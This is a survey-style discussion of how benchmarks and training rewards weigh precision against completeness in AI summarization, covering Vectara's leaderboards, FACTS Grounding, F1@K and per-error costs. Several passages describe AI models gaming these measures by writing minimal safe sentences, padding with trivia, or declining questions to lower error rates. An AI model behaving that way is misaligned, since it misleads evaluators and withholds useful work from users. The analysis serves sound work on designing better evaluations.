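Sufficiency is one kind of reward for coverage. The paper argues that rewarding sufficiency alone encourages the model to write plausible claims that happen to match the target, whether or not the source contained them. GPT-4.1 checked the final summaries, and the table shows the share of claims that contradicted the source and the number of supported claims per summary.

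| Reward | Conversations: contradicted | Conversations: supported claims | Papers: contradicted | Papers: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.04% | 18.7 | 0.50% | 33.0 |
| Task | 7.04% | 23.1 | 0.65% | 47.3 |
| Task and sufficiency | 6.48% | 22.0 | 0.56% | 49.9 |
| Sufficiency and consistency | 10.53% | 20.5 | 0.78% | 63.4 |
| All three | 4.27% | 40.3 | 1.06% | 54.0 |

In conversations, adding the consistency reward to the task and sufficiency rewards lowered contradictions from 6.48% to 4.27%. The paper presents the higher rate without the consistency reward as the effect of speculation, but the experiment never rewards sufficiency alone. Adding sufficiency to the task reward also didn't increase contradictions, which went from 7.04% to 6.48%, a difference small enough to be chance. For scientific papers, 0.56% of claims were contradicted without the consistency reward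 and 1.06% with it, though both rates are very low.

The lower error rate in conversations also came without a drop in the number of errors. Dividing the number of supported claims by their share of the total gives about 44 claims per summary with all three rewards and about 25 without the consistency reward. That works out to roughly 1.9 contradicted claims per summary with all three rewards and 1.6 without consistency. Precision rose because the summaries included many more correct claims.

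Those extra claims seem to have been useful. On the scientific papers, a model that saw only the final summary answered multiple-choice questions, losing a third of a point for each wrong guess. It scored 66.4% when training used all three rewards, 54.4% with the task reward alone and 51.5% with the task and sufficiency rewards.

### Training on corrupted summaries

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, trained small models to summarize with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make a model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected one. The preferred summary in each pair came from the dataset. The rejected one was a corrupted copy, in which a language model had replaced names and other specifics with false ones and reworded some sentences to add unsupported details.

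The paper measures faithfulness as precision and completeness as a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o. It reports that faithfulness is negatively correlated with length, but it gives no coefficient and doesn't show how length varied, so this finding is hard to compare with the experiments on length. Its results by model size show a different relation.

| Parameters | Faithfulness before and after DPO | Completeness before and after DPO |
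|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 → 0.77 | 2.57 → 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 → 0.86 | 3.22 → 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 → 0.93 | 3.30 → 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 → 0.96 | 3.30 → 3.80 |

Larger models were more faithful and generally more complete. This doesn't contradict the remark about length, which could still hold within each model.

Almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain from training was in completeness. Its faithfulness rose only from 0.95 to 0.96, which is within the reported variation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the good summaries alone reached 0.96 for faithfulness and 3.79 for completeness, so the corrupted copies added almost nothing at this size. Part of the completeness gain may also reflect style, because GPT-4o compared each summary with the dataset's own summary, and training had taught the models to write in that style.

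The smallest model benefited more from the corrupted copies, but only when the corruption was fairly light. When the copies had false names and heavy rewording, its faithfulness was 0.71, slightly below its starting score. Lakara and colleagues think that a rejected summary that differs too much in style teaches the model about style instead of accuracy.

### Including exactly the claims supplied

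*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which a model receives a list of short claims and an instruction, such as writing a biography. In the full version, the model must include every claim and add nothing, so it doesn't have to recall facts or decide which ones matter. In the partial version, which covers summarization, it may choose the relevant claims but still may not add any.

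The full version uses F1, with the supplied claims as the key facts, and the partial version uses only precision. On the full tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.1% and GPT-4o 90.5%.

To improve the smaller model, He and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of the task. They then took a list of claims and a text that covered it, removed some claims at random, and had the model write a new text from the shorter list. This gave them pairs for DPO. The original text is the better answer for the full list, but the new text is better for the shorter list, because the original contains claims that aren't on it. Since the better answer depends on the list, the model can't do well by simply preferring short or long answers.

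The trained model, PIC-LM, reached 91.0% on the full tasks, and precision on the partial tasks rose from 73.6% to 93.3%. A model could get a perfect score by copying out the list, but texts made that way averaged 2.0 out of 5 for following the instruction, compared with 3.9 for PIC-LM and 3.75 for the original Llama.

Only 28% of PIC-LM's texts in the full version had a perfect F1, and GPT-4o did no better. A text that leaves out one claim and adds nothing also falls short of a perfect F1, so He and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as models hallucinating in over 70% of outputs.

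The separate tasks are useful for studying the effect of detail because they supplied very different numbers of claims. The table gives the average F1 and the share of texts with a perfect score, both as percentages.

| Task | Claims supplied | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, perfect | PIC-LM, F1 | PIC-LM, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanations | 12.5 | 93.9% | 47.3% | 94.1% | 52.7% |
| Questions for experts | 13.5 | 92.7% | 47.4% | 85.6% | 34.9% |
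| Questions about history | 19.2 | 96.1% | 37.3% | 95.1% | 32.3% |
| Short biographies | 20.1 | 94.0% | 27.0% | 96.0% | 36.0% |
| Long biographies | 50.5 | 91.9% | 7.7% | 94.1% | 8.2% |

PIC-LM had the same F1 with 50 claims as with 12, but its share of perfect texts dropped from 53% to 8%. The formula for the chance of at least one error predicts this drop if the risk per claim stays constant. The tasks differ in subject and style, so they aren't a controlled test of length. Still, when a model is given every fact and told which ones to use, a fourfold increase in detail doesn't seem to reduce accuracy per claim by much.

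The table leaves out a sixth task, which attributed one famous person's life to another, for example by crediting Oscar Wilde with discovering quantum mechanics. On this task, F1 was 23.7% for Llama, 81.0% for PIC-LM and 1.0% for Claude 3.5. Claude's score was low mainly because it declined to write false biographies, so a low faithfulness score can reflect a refusal to state falsehoods.

On news summaries, DPO raised PIC-LM's precision from 94.0% to 96.8% but lowered the share of summaries without any unsupported claim from 69.5% to about 56.5%. (The paper's table has 49.3%, which is inconsistent with the average it reports.) After this training, the model also had trouble keeping to the limit of 20 to 25 words. Longer summaries with more claims would explain why precision rose even though fewer summaries were free of unsupported claims.

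### Deleting a claim or making it vaguer

When a model is unsure of a claim, it can leave the claim out or make it less specific. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a procedure for making claims less specific that needs no additional training. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and states how confident it is in each. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and then rewrites the answer from the remaining claims.

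The Harwick summary, for example, gave the length of the bridge closure as eight weeks instead of eleven. Suppose the model is 60% confident in "eight weeks", 75% in "about two months" and 97% in "several weeks". With a threshold of 90%, it would write "several weeks". Deleting the claim would also bring the summary's precision to 100%, but readers wouldn't learn that the closure is long.

Precision can't distinguish these two repairs, so Goren and colleagues also measure how much information an answer retains. A claim carries more information if it rules out more possibilities, so "born in London" counts for more than "born in England". Raising the confidence threshold lowers both the error rate and the amount of information, and a good method loses little information for each error it avoids.

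Researchers tested five models on two sets of questions, using an automatic checker that looked for evidence in Wikipedia. Making claims vaguer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and completeness than deleting them. The improvement was up to 35.6% on a measure that averages the error rate over all levels of retained information. Making claims vaguer also outperformed six other methods, including having the model revise its own answer.

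The procedure relies on the model being more confident in correct claims than in wrong ones. If a model is 97% confident in a wrong date, the procedure keeps the date. The tests also had models write from memory. When there is a source, looking up a number is usually better than making it less specific.

Vaguer wording can also introduce errors. If a source says a drug "reduced deaths in men over 60", dropping "in men over 60" makes the claim broader than the source supports. A summarizer that makes claims vaguer has to check that each new claim follows from the original.

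## How public hallucination leaderboards treat length

Developers want their models to rank well on public leaderboards, so scoring that favors short summaries gives them a reason to build models that write less. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs the main leaderboard for summaries. It ranks models by the share of their summaries that contain any error, so a model that makes more claims per summary has more chances to fail.

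### One verdict per summary

Vectara launched a new version of its leaderboard in late 2025 because the top models' scores on the old one were so close together. It has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words) from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Roughly half are simple texts, such as a news article about panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a technical manual on how a device starts up.

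The prompt asks for a "concise and factual summary" that uses only the passage, infers nothing and never exceeds 20% of the passage's length. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then gives the summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that line, however many errors each contains. (In a test described in Vectara's *Hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive*, one recent version of HHEM caught at least 75.8% of faulty summaries, whatever the source's length.)

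Vectara also publishes each model's average summary length and its answer rate, which is the share of articles it summarized. Vectara doesn't adjust the hallucination rate for either figure, and it doesn't score completeness. A model could therefore reach a rate near zero by writing one safe sentence about every article.

A model could also lower its hallucination rate by refusing to summarize some articles. The prompt tells models to reply with a fixed sentence if they can't summarize a text, and Vectara leaves those articles out of the calculation. Suppose a model would make errors on 10% of articles but refuses half of those and no others. Its answer rate would be 95%, and its hallucination rate would drop to 5.3%. It would still qualify for Vectara's chart of the top 25 models, which requires an answer rate of at least 95%. No real model can predict its own errors that well, but the example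 shows why readers have to consider the two rates together. The older version avoided this problem by scoring models only on the 831 documents that all of them had summarized.

### What the 20% cap equalizes

The cap limits every model's summary to 20% of the article's length. For a 300-word article the maximum is 60 words, so summaries can't differ much in length. For a 20,000-word article it is 4,000 words, so one model can write 200 words and another 2,000. Vectara describes no penalty for exceeding the cap. Even summaries of equal length can contain different numbers of claims.

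These differences can have a large effect on the hallucination rate. Suppose two models summarize 5,000-word articles, each making 20 claims per hundred words and getting one claim in a thousand wrong, and that errors are independent. The first writes 150-word summaries with 30 claims each, and 3% of them contain an error. The second writes 900-word summaries with 180 claims each, so 16% contain an error. Both models have 99.9% precision and stay under the cap.

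Vectara sorted the articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates were generally higher for longer articles. Longer articles may be harder to summarize accurately, but the cap also allows longer summaries of them, so this result doesn't separate the effect of article length from the effect of summary length.

### The launch results

Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 3.3%. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Several other models that reason before answering also had rates above 10%. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* published the last full table for the older version, which covers some of the same models on short documents, mostly news articles.

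| Model | Older version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3%, or 7.7% for the May 2025 update | Over 10% |

Flash-Lite's hallucination rate hardly changed on the longer articles, while gpt-oss-120b's at least quadrupled. On the short documents, the two models' summaries were almost the same length, averaging 78 and 82 words. Their lengths may have differed more on the longer articles, but Vectara's launch announcement charts only the hallucination rates.

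Extra length could in principle explain the whole gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro. If both models had the same risk of error per claim and errors were independent, Gemini 3 Pro would need to make about 4.4 times as many claims per summary as Flash-Lite. That is a big difference, though the cap allows it on long articles. If errors cluster, the ratio would have to be even larger.

The gap has other plausible explanations. A reasoning model may connect facts from different parts of an article, which the prompt forbids if the connection is an inference. The detector may also reject correct statements whose evidence is spread across several passages. Or the reasoning models may misread long documents more often. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since with more than 7,000 summaries per model it would rarely move a rate by even one percentage point. But a larger set of articles doesn't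 remove a bias toward short summaries. Counting the claims in each summary would show how much of the gap comes from length.

### Length and error rate across 161 models

The August 2025 table lists the hallucination rate and average summary length for 161 models. Models that wrote longer summaries tended to have slightly higher rates. The rank correlation, which compares how models rank on the two measures and runs from −1 to 1, is 0.18. The 40 models with the lowest rates averaged 77 words per summary, the next two groups of 40 averaged 81 each, and the 41 with the highest rates averaged 89.

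Some very weak models make the correlation look smaller. Flan-T5 Large averaged 21 words per summary but had a hallucination rate of 18.3%, and Apple's OpenELM 3B averaged 47 words with a rate of 24.8%. Among the 97 models with rates below 5%, the correlation is 0.36. The 5% cutoff is arbitrary, and another would give a different correlation. Even among these 97 models, differences in ability seem to hide some of the relation between length and hallucination rate.

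Neither correlation shows that writing more causes errors. Many of the 161 models are versions of one another, so they aren't independent observations, and developers who train for accuracy may also train for brevity. The lengths are also averages, and all but three fall between 58 and 141 words, so we can learn little from them about very detailed summaries. The documents were short and the old prompt had no length cap, so the result may not apply to the new version.

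Some close relatives in the table go against the general trend.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 1.4% | 96.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 4.9% | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 7.7% | 138.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.1% | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.8% | 61.5 |

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 wrote longer summaries and had fewer failures. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, hallucinated more than V3, which doesn't, and Vectara's *Deepseek-R1 hallucinates more than Deepseek-V3* calls the gap surprising. Longer summaries can't explain it, because R1's were shorter than V3's. The update to R1 nearly doubled the length of its summaries and halved its hallucination rate. So on short articles, at least, neither reasoning nor length reliably raises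 the hallucination rate.

Length still affects the ranking when models have similar rates. One summary out of 831 equals 0.12 percentage points, so the first-place model, at 0.6%, had about one failure fewer than the second-place model, at 0.7%. If a model with a rate of 1.0% wrote 30% more at the same risk per claim, its rate would rise to 1.3% and it would drop from sixth place to about tenth.

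Adjusting for length can also reverse the order of two models. Google's small Gemma 3 4B had a hallucination rate of 3.7% with 64-word summaries, compared with 4.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with 107-word summaries. If each model's errors were spread evenly over its words, 100-word summaries would give Gemma a rate of 5.7% and Claude 3.9%. This correction is crude because it assumes that a model asked for a longer summary would keep making errors at the same rate per word. But the published ranking implicitly treats the extra 43 words in Claude's summaries as worth nothing to the reader.

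### FaithJudge puts a wordy model near the top

Vectara's second leaderboard uses FaithJudge, which shows a language model annotated examples of errors before the model checks a new summary. Tamber and colleagues built the leaderboard to cover summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. It also counts faulty responses rather than faulty claims.

*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for 12 models, from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5 72B. GPT-4o's rate is 15.85%, about ten times its 1.5% in the August 2025 table. Models that look nearly perfect on one leaderboard can therefore fail often on another, and the rates aren't comparable between them.

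The models' order also differs between the two leaderboards. Here are five of the 12 models, with their rates on each and their average summary lengths from the August table.

| Model | FaithJudge rate | Vectara rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 9.78% | 7.7% | 138.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.94% | 1.2% | 77.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.52% | 0.8% | 79.5 |
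| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.05% | 4.4% | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.74% | 4.3% | 80.0 |

Of the 12 models, the updated R1 has the highest Vectara hallucination rate but the third-lowest FaithJudge rate. It also wrote the longest summaries of the 12 in the August table. If length alone had caused its high Vectara rate, its FaithJudge rate should also be high, unless it wrote much less for the other tasks. It may have done so, but the list gives no lengths. Differences in the tasks or the detectors could also explain the change in order.

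### FACTS Grounding rejects evasive answers first

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), gives a model a document and a request, and several AI models judge the response in two stages. They first disqualify responses that don't sufficiently address the request. A response that passes counts as accurate only if the document fully supports it. The final score is the average of the judges' scores over all the examples.

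If a model summarizes the Harwick article as "The article is about a bridge," Vectara's detector should pass the sentence because the article supports it. The FACTS judges should disqualify it, and the model would lose credit for that example. If the model refused outright, it should also lose credit on FACTS, whereas Vectara would exclude the article from the model's hallucination rate.

However, the first stage sets only a minimum. Judges might disagree about whether "Harwick council has voted to close the Mill Street bridge" sufficiently addresses a request for a summary. If it does, it earns as much credit as a summary with all six key facts. Detail beyond the minimum therefore adds a risk of error without earning more credit.

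According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, models' grounding scores range from 62% to 74%. If every failure came from an unsupported claim, and errors were independent and equally likely per claim, the lowest-scoring model would have to make about 1.6 times as many claims as the highest-scoring one to produce this gap. Two models could plausibly differ that much in detail. Some failures must come from the first stage, though, and the overall score doesn't show whether a model's answers failed because they contained too little or because they included unsupported claims.

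Leaving out the questions a model declines can change its score. In another part of the FACTS suite, which tests knowledge without a document, GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions. It correctly answered 64.3% of the questions it attempted, or 55.7% of all the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45%. Vectara's hallucination rate is like the 64.3% figure because it covers only the articles a model agreed to summarize.

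### Error rates without counts of correct claims

The error rates that AI laboratories publish when they release models can have the same gap. For GPT-5 and some earlier models, OpenAI charted average hallucination rates on two sets of LongFact questions and on the biographies from FActScore. These tests measure factuality, since the models had no source to summarize. Without web browsing, the rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7% across seven models and the three sets of questions. With browsing, the rates for five of those models ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%.

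Neither chart gives the number of correct claims. A model with a 2% error rate might make ten claims per answer or fifty, and the charts would look the same. The comparison with browsing is also hard to interpret without counts, because browsing probably helps models find the right facts but could also change how much they write. A chart like these would even have shown an improvement for the model whose biographies shrank to three words during training.

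The missing counts should take little extra work to provide, because FActScore already splits each answer into claims and counts the supported ones to calculate the error rate. Two charts from one company don't establish what other laboratories do, but they show that a developer can report low error rates without revealing how much information its models' answers contained.

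## Ways to weigh accuracy against completeness in a ranking

A benchmark that measures both accuracy and completeness needs a rule for turning the two scores into a ranking, and which model comes first can depend on that rule. Suppose three models summarize the same source, which has 20 key facts.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Key facts covered | Precision | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
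| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 40% |
| B | 25 | 24 | 1 | 16 | 96% | 80% |
| C | 40 | 35 | 5 | 19 | 87.5% | 95% |

A is the most accurate and least complete, C is the most complete and least accurate, and B is in between on both. Each ranks first under at least one rule that researchers use.

### Error rates, averages and F-scores

A ranks first by summary-level error rate because it wrote the only summary without an unsupported claim. B and C both fail, although B made one error and C made five. This rule takes little work to apply, since it needs one verdict per summary and no list of key facts. It is also easy to exploit, because a model can score well by writing one safe sentence.

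The plain average of precision and completeness ranks C first with 0.91, ahead of B with 0.88 and A with 0.70. Lakara and colleagues judge their models mainly by a similar average. But in an average, a perfect score on one measure can make up for near failure on the other. A single correct sentence containing one key fact would have 100% precision, 5% completeness and an average of 0.53. It would score higher under Lakara and colleagues' version, because they apparently divide their completeness rating by five, so the worst possible rating, 1, still counts as 0.2. A completely faithful summary with that rating would average 0.60, just below the 0.62 that their smallest model averaged before training.

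F1 is the harmonic mean of the two measures, which stays close to the lower one. With *P* for precision and *R* for completeness,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The single safe sentence now scores 0.10. C still comes first, with 0.91 against 0.87 for B and 0.57 for A.

A more general version has a setting, β, for the relative importance of completeness:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Values of β below 1 favor precision. F0.5, a common choice, gives A 0.77, B 0.92 and C 0.89, so B ranks first. A ranks first when β is below 0.18, B when it is between 0.18 and about 0.72, and C when it is higher.

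All these scores implicitly weigh errors against omissions, and the weighting changes with the summary's length. One more unsupported claim would lower the plain average as much as losing 1.8 key facts for A, 0.7 for B and 0.4 for C. An error therefore lowers the score less in a long summary, though probably nobody decided that it should.

Padding a summary with trivial claims can raise its F0.5 score. If C added 40 trivial but true claims, its precision would rise from 87.5% to 93.8% and its F0.5 from 0.89 to 0.94, which would put it ahead of B. C would still have made the same five errors, and the reader would have learned nothing more of use.

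Averages and F-scores require a verdict on every claim and a single list of key facts for all the models. They also require a rule for scoring empty summaries, and the choice of rule can greatly change the results. Amatya and colleagues gave answers without any claims a precision of zero. If they had excluded those answers, the model with near-empty answers would have had a precision of 78% instead of 10% on their fact-seeking instructions.

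### F1@K and the number of claims wanted

F1@K does without a list of key facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, used it to score long answers against web search results. It replaces completeness with the number of supported claims, *S*, divided by the number wanted, *K*:

$$R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right)$$

Precision and *R*ₖ then go into the usual F1 formula. With a suitable *K*, any of the three models can win.

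| *K* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Song, Kim and Iyyer set *K* to the median number of claims in all the models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims instead. Either way, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Here the median number of claims is 25, and B ranks first. If A were replaced by a model that makes as many claims as C, the median would be 40 and C would rank first, even though neither B nor C had changed.

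Amatya and colleagues found that a different pool of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, so they fixed *K* at 20 for biographies and 19 for the other instructions. Jafari and colleagues object to the whole approach because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. They argue that nobody can work this out from what a group of models wrote.

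A developer could exploit the median by entering several wordy versions of the same model, which would raise *K* and hurt terse competitors. Irrelevant claims also count in full. F1@K is useful when no list of key facts exists, but for summaries, evaluators can write one from the source.

### A cost for each unsupported claim

A benchmark can state the exchange rate openly by counting the key facts covered and subtracting a cost, *c*, for each unsupported claim:

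$$\text{Score}=\text{key facts covered}-c\times\text{unsupported claims}$$

If *c* is 4, one unsupported claim does as much damage as four missing key facts.

| Cost *c* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | −1 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | −31 |

C covers three more key facts than B but has four more errors, so C ranks first when *c* is below 0.75. B covers eight more key facts than A and has one more error, so B ranks first when *c* is between 0.75 and 8, and A ranks first only when *c* is above 8.

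The cost also determines how sure a model should be before it adds a claim. Suppose a claim would cover a new key fact if it is right, and the chance of that is *p*. Adding it gains *p* key facts on average and costs *c*(1 − *p*), so it is worthwhile if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

At a cost of 0.75 the threshold is 43%, and at 8 it is 89%.

Tests of short answers already work like this, with a model's refusal to answer corresponding to an omitted claim. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering improves the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) makes the penalty four times the gain, which raises the threshold to 80%.

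Whether the models know the penalty for errors also matters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the required confidence in the instructions, partly because students would also complain about an exam that didn't specify its penalty for errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* kept its penalty secret to measure how cautious commercial products are as sold. Both approaches are reasonable. A secret penalty measures a model's default caution, and a stated one also measures whether the model can adjust. For example, C might drop its weakest claims if it were told in the prompt that each error cancels out four key facts.

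Padding a summary with true but minor details doesn't change this score. To discourage padding, a benchmark can set a length limit or subtract a small penalty for every claim, right or wrong, as *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does in training. With a penalty of 0.1 key facts per claim, C would beat B only if *c* were below 0.375.

The method needs the same data as F1, and it is more exposed to false alarms, because it multiplies them by *c*. When two of the researchers working with Amatya checked 300 of their tool's verdicts, they agreed with each other on most. On those claims, the tool was right about 97% of the ones it had accepted but only 65% of the ones it had rejected. That tool searches the web, and a check against a supplied source may do better. But if 35% of the errors in this example were false alarms, C would beat B up to a cost of about 1.15 instead of 0.75. (Dividing each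 score by the number of key facts in the source would also keep long sources from dominating the total.)

No experiment can find a *c* that is right for every purpose. Even within medicine, the harm ratings from the two clinical studies imply values of about 2.6, which would rank B first, and 0.6, which would rank C first. A journalist looking for leads in a long report may tolerate several false ones because somebody will check them before publication, whereas a patient reading discharge instructions probably won't check anything.

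### Minimum standards

Another approach is to set a minimum on one measure and rank by the other. Among summaries with at least 95% precision, B is the most complete, so it ranks first. If the minimum is 97%, only A qualifies, and if it is 85%, C ranks first. The minimum can also apply to completeness, much as FACTS Grounding first rejects answers that don't address the request. Among summaries that cover at least 75% of the key facts, B ranks first because it is the most precise.

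A minimum accuracy is easy to explain, and it suits a buyer who would never accept a model below that level. However, a tiny difference near the minimum can have a large effect on the ranking. If one more of B's 25 claims were wrong, its precision would fall to 92%, and A would rank first under the 95% rule despite covering half as many key facts.

The rule needs many sources because a model can miss the minimum by chance. If a model's true precision is 96%, with 25 claims per summary and independent errors, it would miss a 95% minimum about one time in five when tested on ten sources, but less than 1% of the time on a hundred.

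Developers can exploit a minimum precision requirement by aiming just above it. If the minimum were 95%, the developer of a model with 99% precision could let it add speculative claims until its precision fell to 95%, because once a model meets the minimum, only completeness affects its rank.

### Summaries of equal length

A benchmark can also remove most of the difference in length by capping it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a competition for report-writing systems that limited reports to 2,000 characters for some topics and 10,000 for others. The organizers published the share of supported sentences, the share of key facts covered, and the F1 of the two. A key fact counted only if the sentence that mentioned it was supported by its citations, which kept unsupported sentences from earning credit for completeness.

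A fixed length limit favors dense writing, and a model may save room by cutting the qualifiers that keep a claim accurate. A model can also still gain precision by writing less than the limit allows, so the ranking has to show completeness scores alongside precision.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) dealt with unequal lengths by asking people to judge how good each summary was for its length. Given a 100-token summary and a 200-token one, raters decided which had used its space better. This method needs no new summaries, but raters have to imagine how good a summary of each length could be.

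A simpler adjustment is to divide by length. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports the number of key facts covered per sentence. Per claim, A covers 0.80 key facts, B 0.64 and C 0.48, so A ranks first. This kind of score works better as a supplement than alone, because it again favors very short summaries, and a model can raise its score per sentence by writing longer sentences. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) recommends reporting length separately for a similar reason. It found that two systems had nearly the same ROUGE score even though one wrote summaries about 40% longer.

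Statistical adjustment estimates how precise each model's summaries would be at a common length. A straight line fitted to the three models' precision falls by about 0.42 percentage points per claim. At 25 claims, the adjusted precision is 93.8% for both A and C and 96% for B. The calculation assumes that A would make about as many errors as C in a summary of 40 claims, which only longer summaries from A could confirm. Padding could also raise a model's adjusted precision, since the adjustment adds about six percentage points for 15 extra claims.

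### Judging models against a reference curve

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, developed a better form of matched comparison, though they matched summaries by the amount of text copied from the source instead of by length. A summarizer can become more faithful just by copying more, and they wanted to know whether methods for reducing errors did anything beyond that.

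They built a reference curve in four steps.

1. They sorted the training examples by the share of words in each human summary that also appeared in the source, and divided them into four groups.
2. They trained a copy of the same model, BART, on each group. This gave them four models that copied different amounts, none of which had any special training for accuracy.
3. For each model, three people judged whether the source supported each of 200 summaries. The faithfulness score is the share of these judgments that were positive.
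4. They plotted faithfulness against copying and joined the four points.

A method improves on the reference only if it lies above the curve, meaning it is more faithful than an ordinary model that copies just as much. The paper calls the share of copied words "coverage", a term that often means completeness elsewhere.

On a set of news headlines, the four reference models copied 50%, 61%, 74% and 87% of their words and had faithfulness scores of 71.8, 79.5, 86.7 and 89.2. The table shows the score expected for every other system at its level of copying, using straight-line interpolation between these four points.

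| System | Words copied | Faithfulness | Expected from the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the examples | 76.1% | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Two methods for reducing errors, Loss Truncation and DAE, beat ordinary BART by three or four points, but that gain disappears when they are compared with the curve. The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, takes one summary from each of the four reference models and picks the least copied one that a classifier labels faithful. It scored only slightly higher than ordinary BART but copied much less. The way of comparing systems is more useful today than the results, because differences of a point or two could be chance with 200 summaries per system, and the task was to write an eight-word headline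 from one sentence.

The same method works with completeness instead of copying. Suppose A and C were one reference model writing at two lengths. A straight line between them gives an expected precision of 90.9% at B's completeness of 80%. B's actual precision is 96%, about five points higher.

Ladhak and colleagues needed training data with varied amounts of copying. To vary length, benchmark designers could instead prompt one model for summaries of five or six lengths. They would have to publish that model and keep it fixed, because a weak reference model would make every competitor look good.

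Matching models on only one quality also lets them raise their scores by changing another. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded it for the share of supported sentences. That share rose from 87% to 99%, but copied text also rose from 39% to 73% of the words, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. When a penalty discouraged copying, the model declined nearly two thirds of the questions. Matching only on copying could leave the shorter answers and the refusals undetected, so Pham and colleagues track copying, length, refusals and empty sentences together.

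### Weighting facts by importance

A benchmark can also give important facts more weight. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into a weight, *w*. Weighted completeness is then

$$R_w=\frac{\text{total weight of the facts covered}}{\text{total weight of all the facts}}$$

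Suppose eight of the 20 key facts have a weight of 1, the other twelve have a weight of 0.25, and all three models cover the eight important ones. A's completeness rises from 40% to 73%, B's from 80% to 91%, and C's from 95% to 98%. The F1 scores are now 0.84 for A, 0.93 for B and 0.92 for C. B overtakes C because the three extra facts that C covered are minor and no longer make up for its errors.

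Jafari and colleagues found that models were fairly good at including a few highly important facts but less reliable at including the full set. A completeness score that counts every fact equally therefore probably exaggerates how much a typical reader misses.

Agreeing on the weights is difficult because a specialist and a patient would rate the same facts differently. A model trained on one judge's ratings could also learn that judge's tastes. A coarser scheme is easier to defend. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) marks each point as required or optional, and people can probably agree on those labels more often than on five-point ratings. A benchmark could then hold summaries to the required facts and give partial credit for the rest.

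A benchmark that weights the key facts still penalizes every unsupported claim equally. To be consistent, it would also have to weight errors by severity, and someone would have to judge how severe each one is.

### Faithfulness first, or equal weight?

He and colleagues put faithfulness first by scoring summarization on precision alone, because a summary should contain only the most relevant material. They also argue that a model should be able to avoid all unsupported claims when it has been given everything it needs. Another reason for putting faithfulness first is that readers expect a summary to leave things out, but not to add things that aren't in the source.

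Jafari and colleagues argue that omissions should be taken as seriously as errors, and they describe incompleteness as a major remaining weakness of language models. Their figures support this on one set of requests, where precision was 20–33% and recall only 4–9%. On LongFact, however, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Another reason to take omissions seriously is that they can be harder to catch. A reader can look up a doubtful claim in the source, but may have to read all of it to find an omission.

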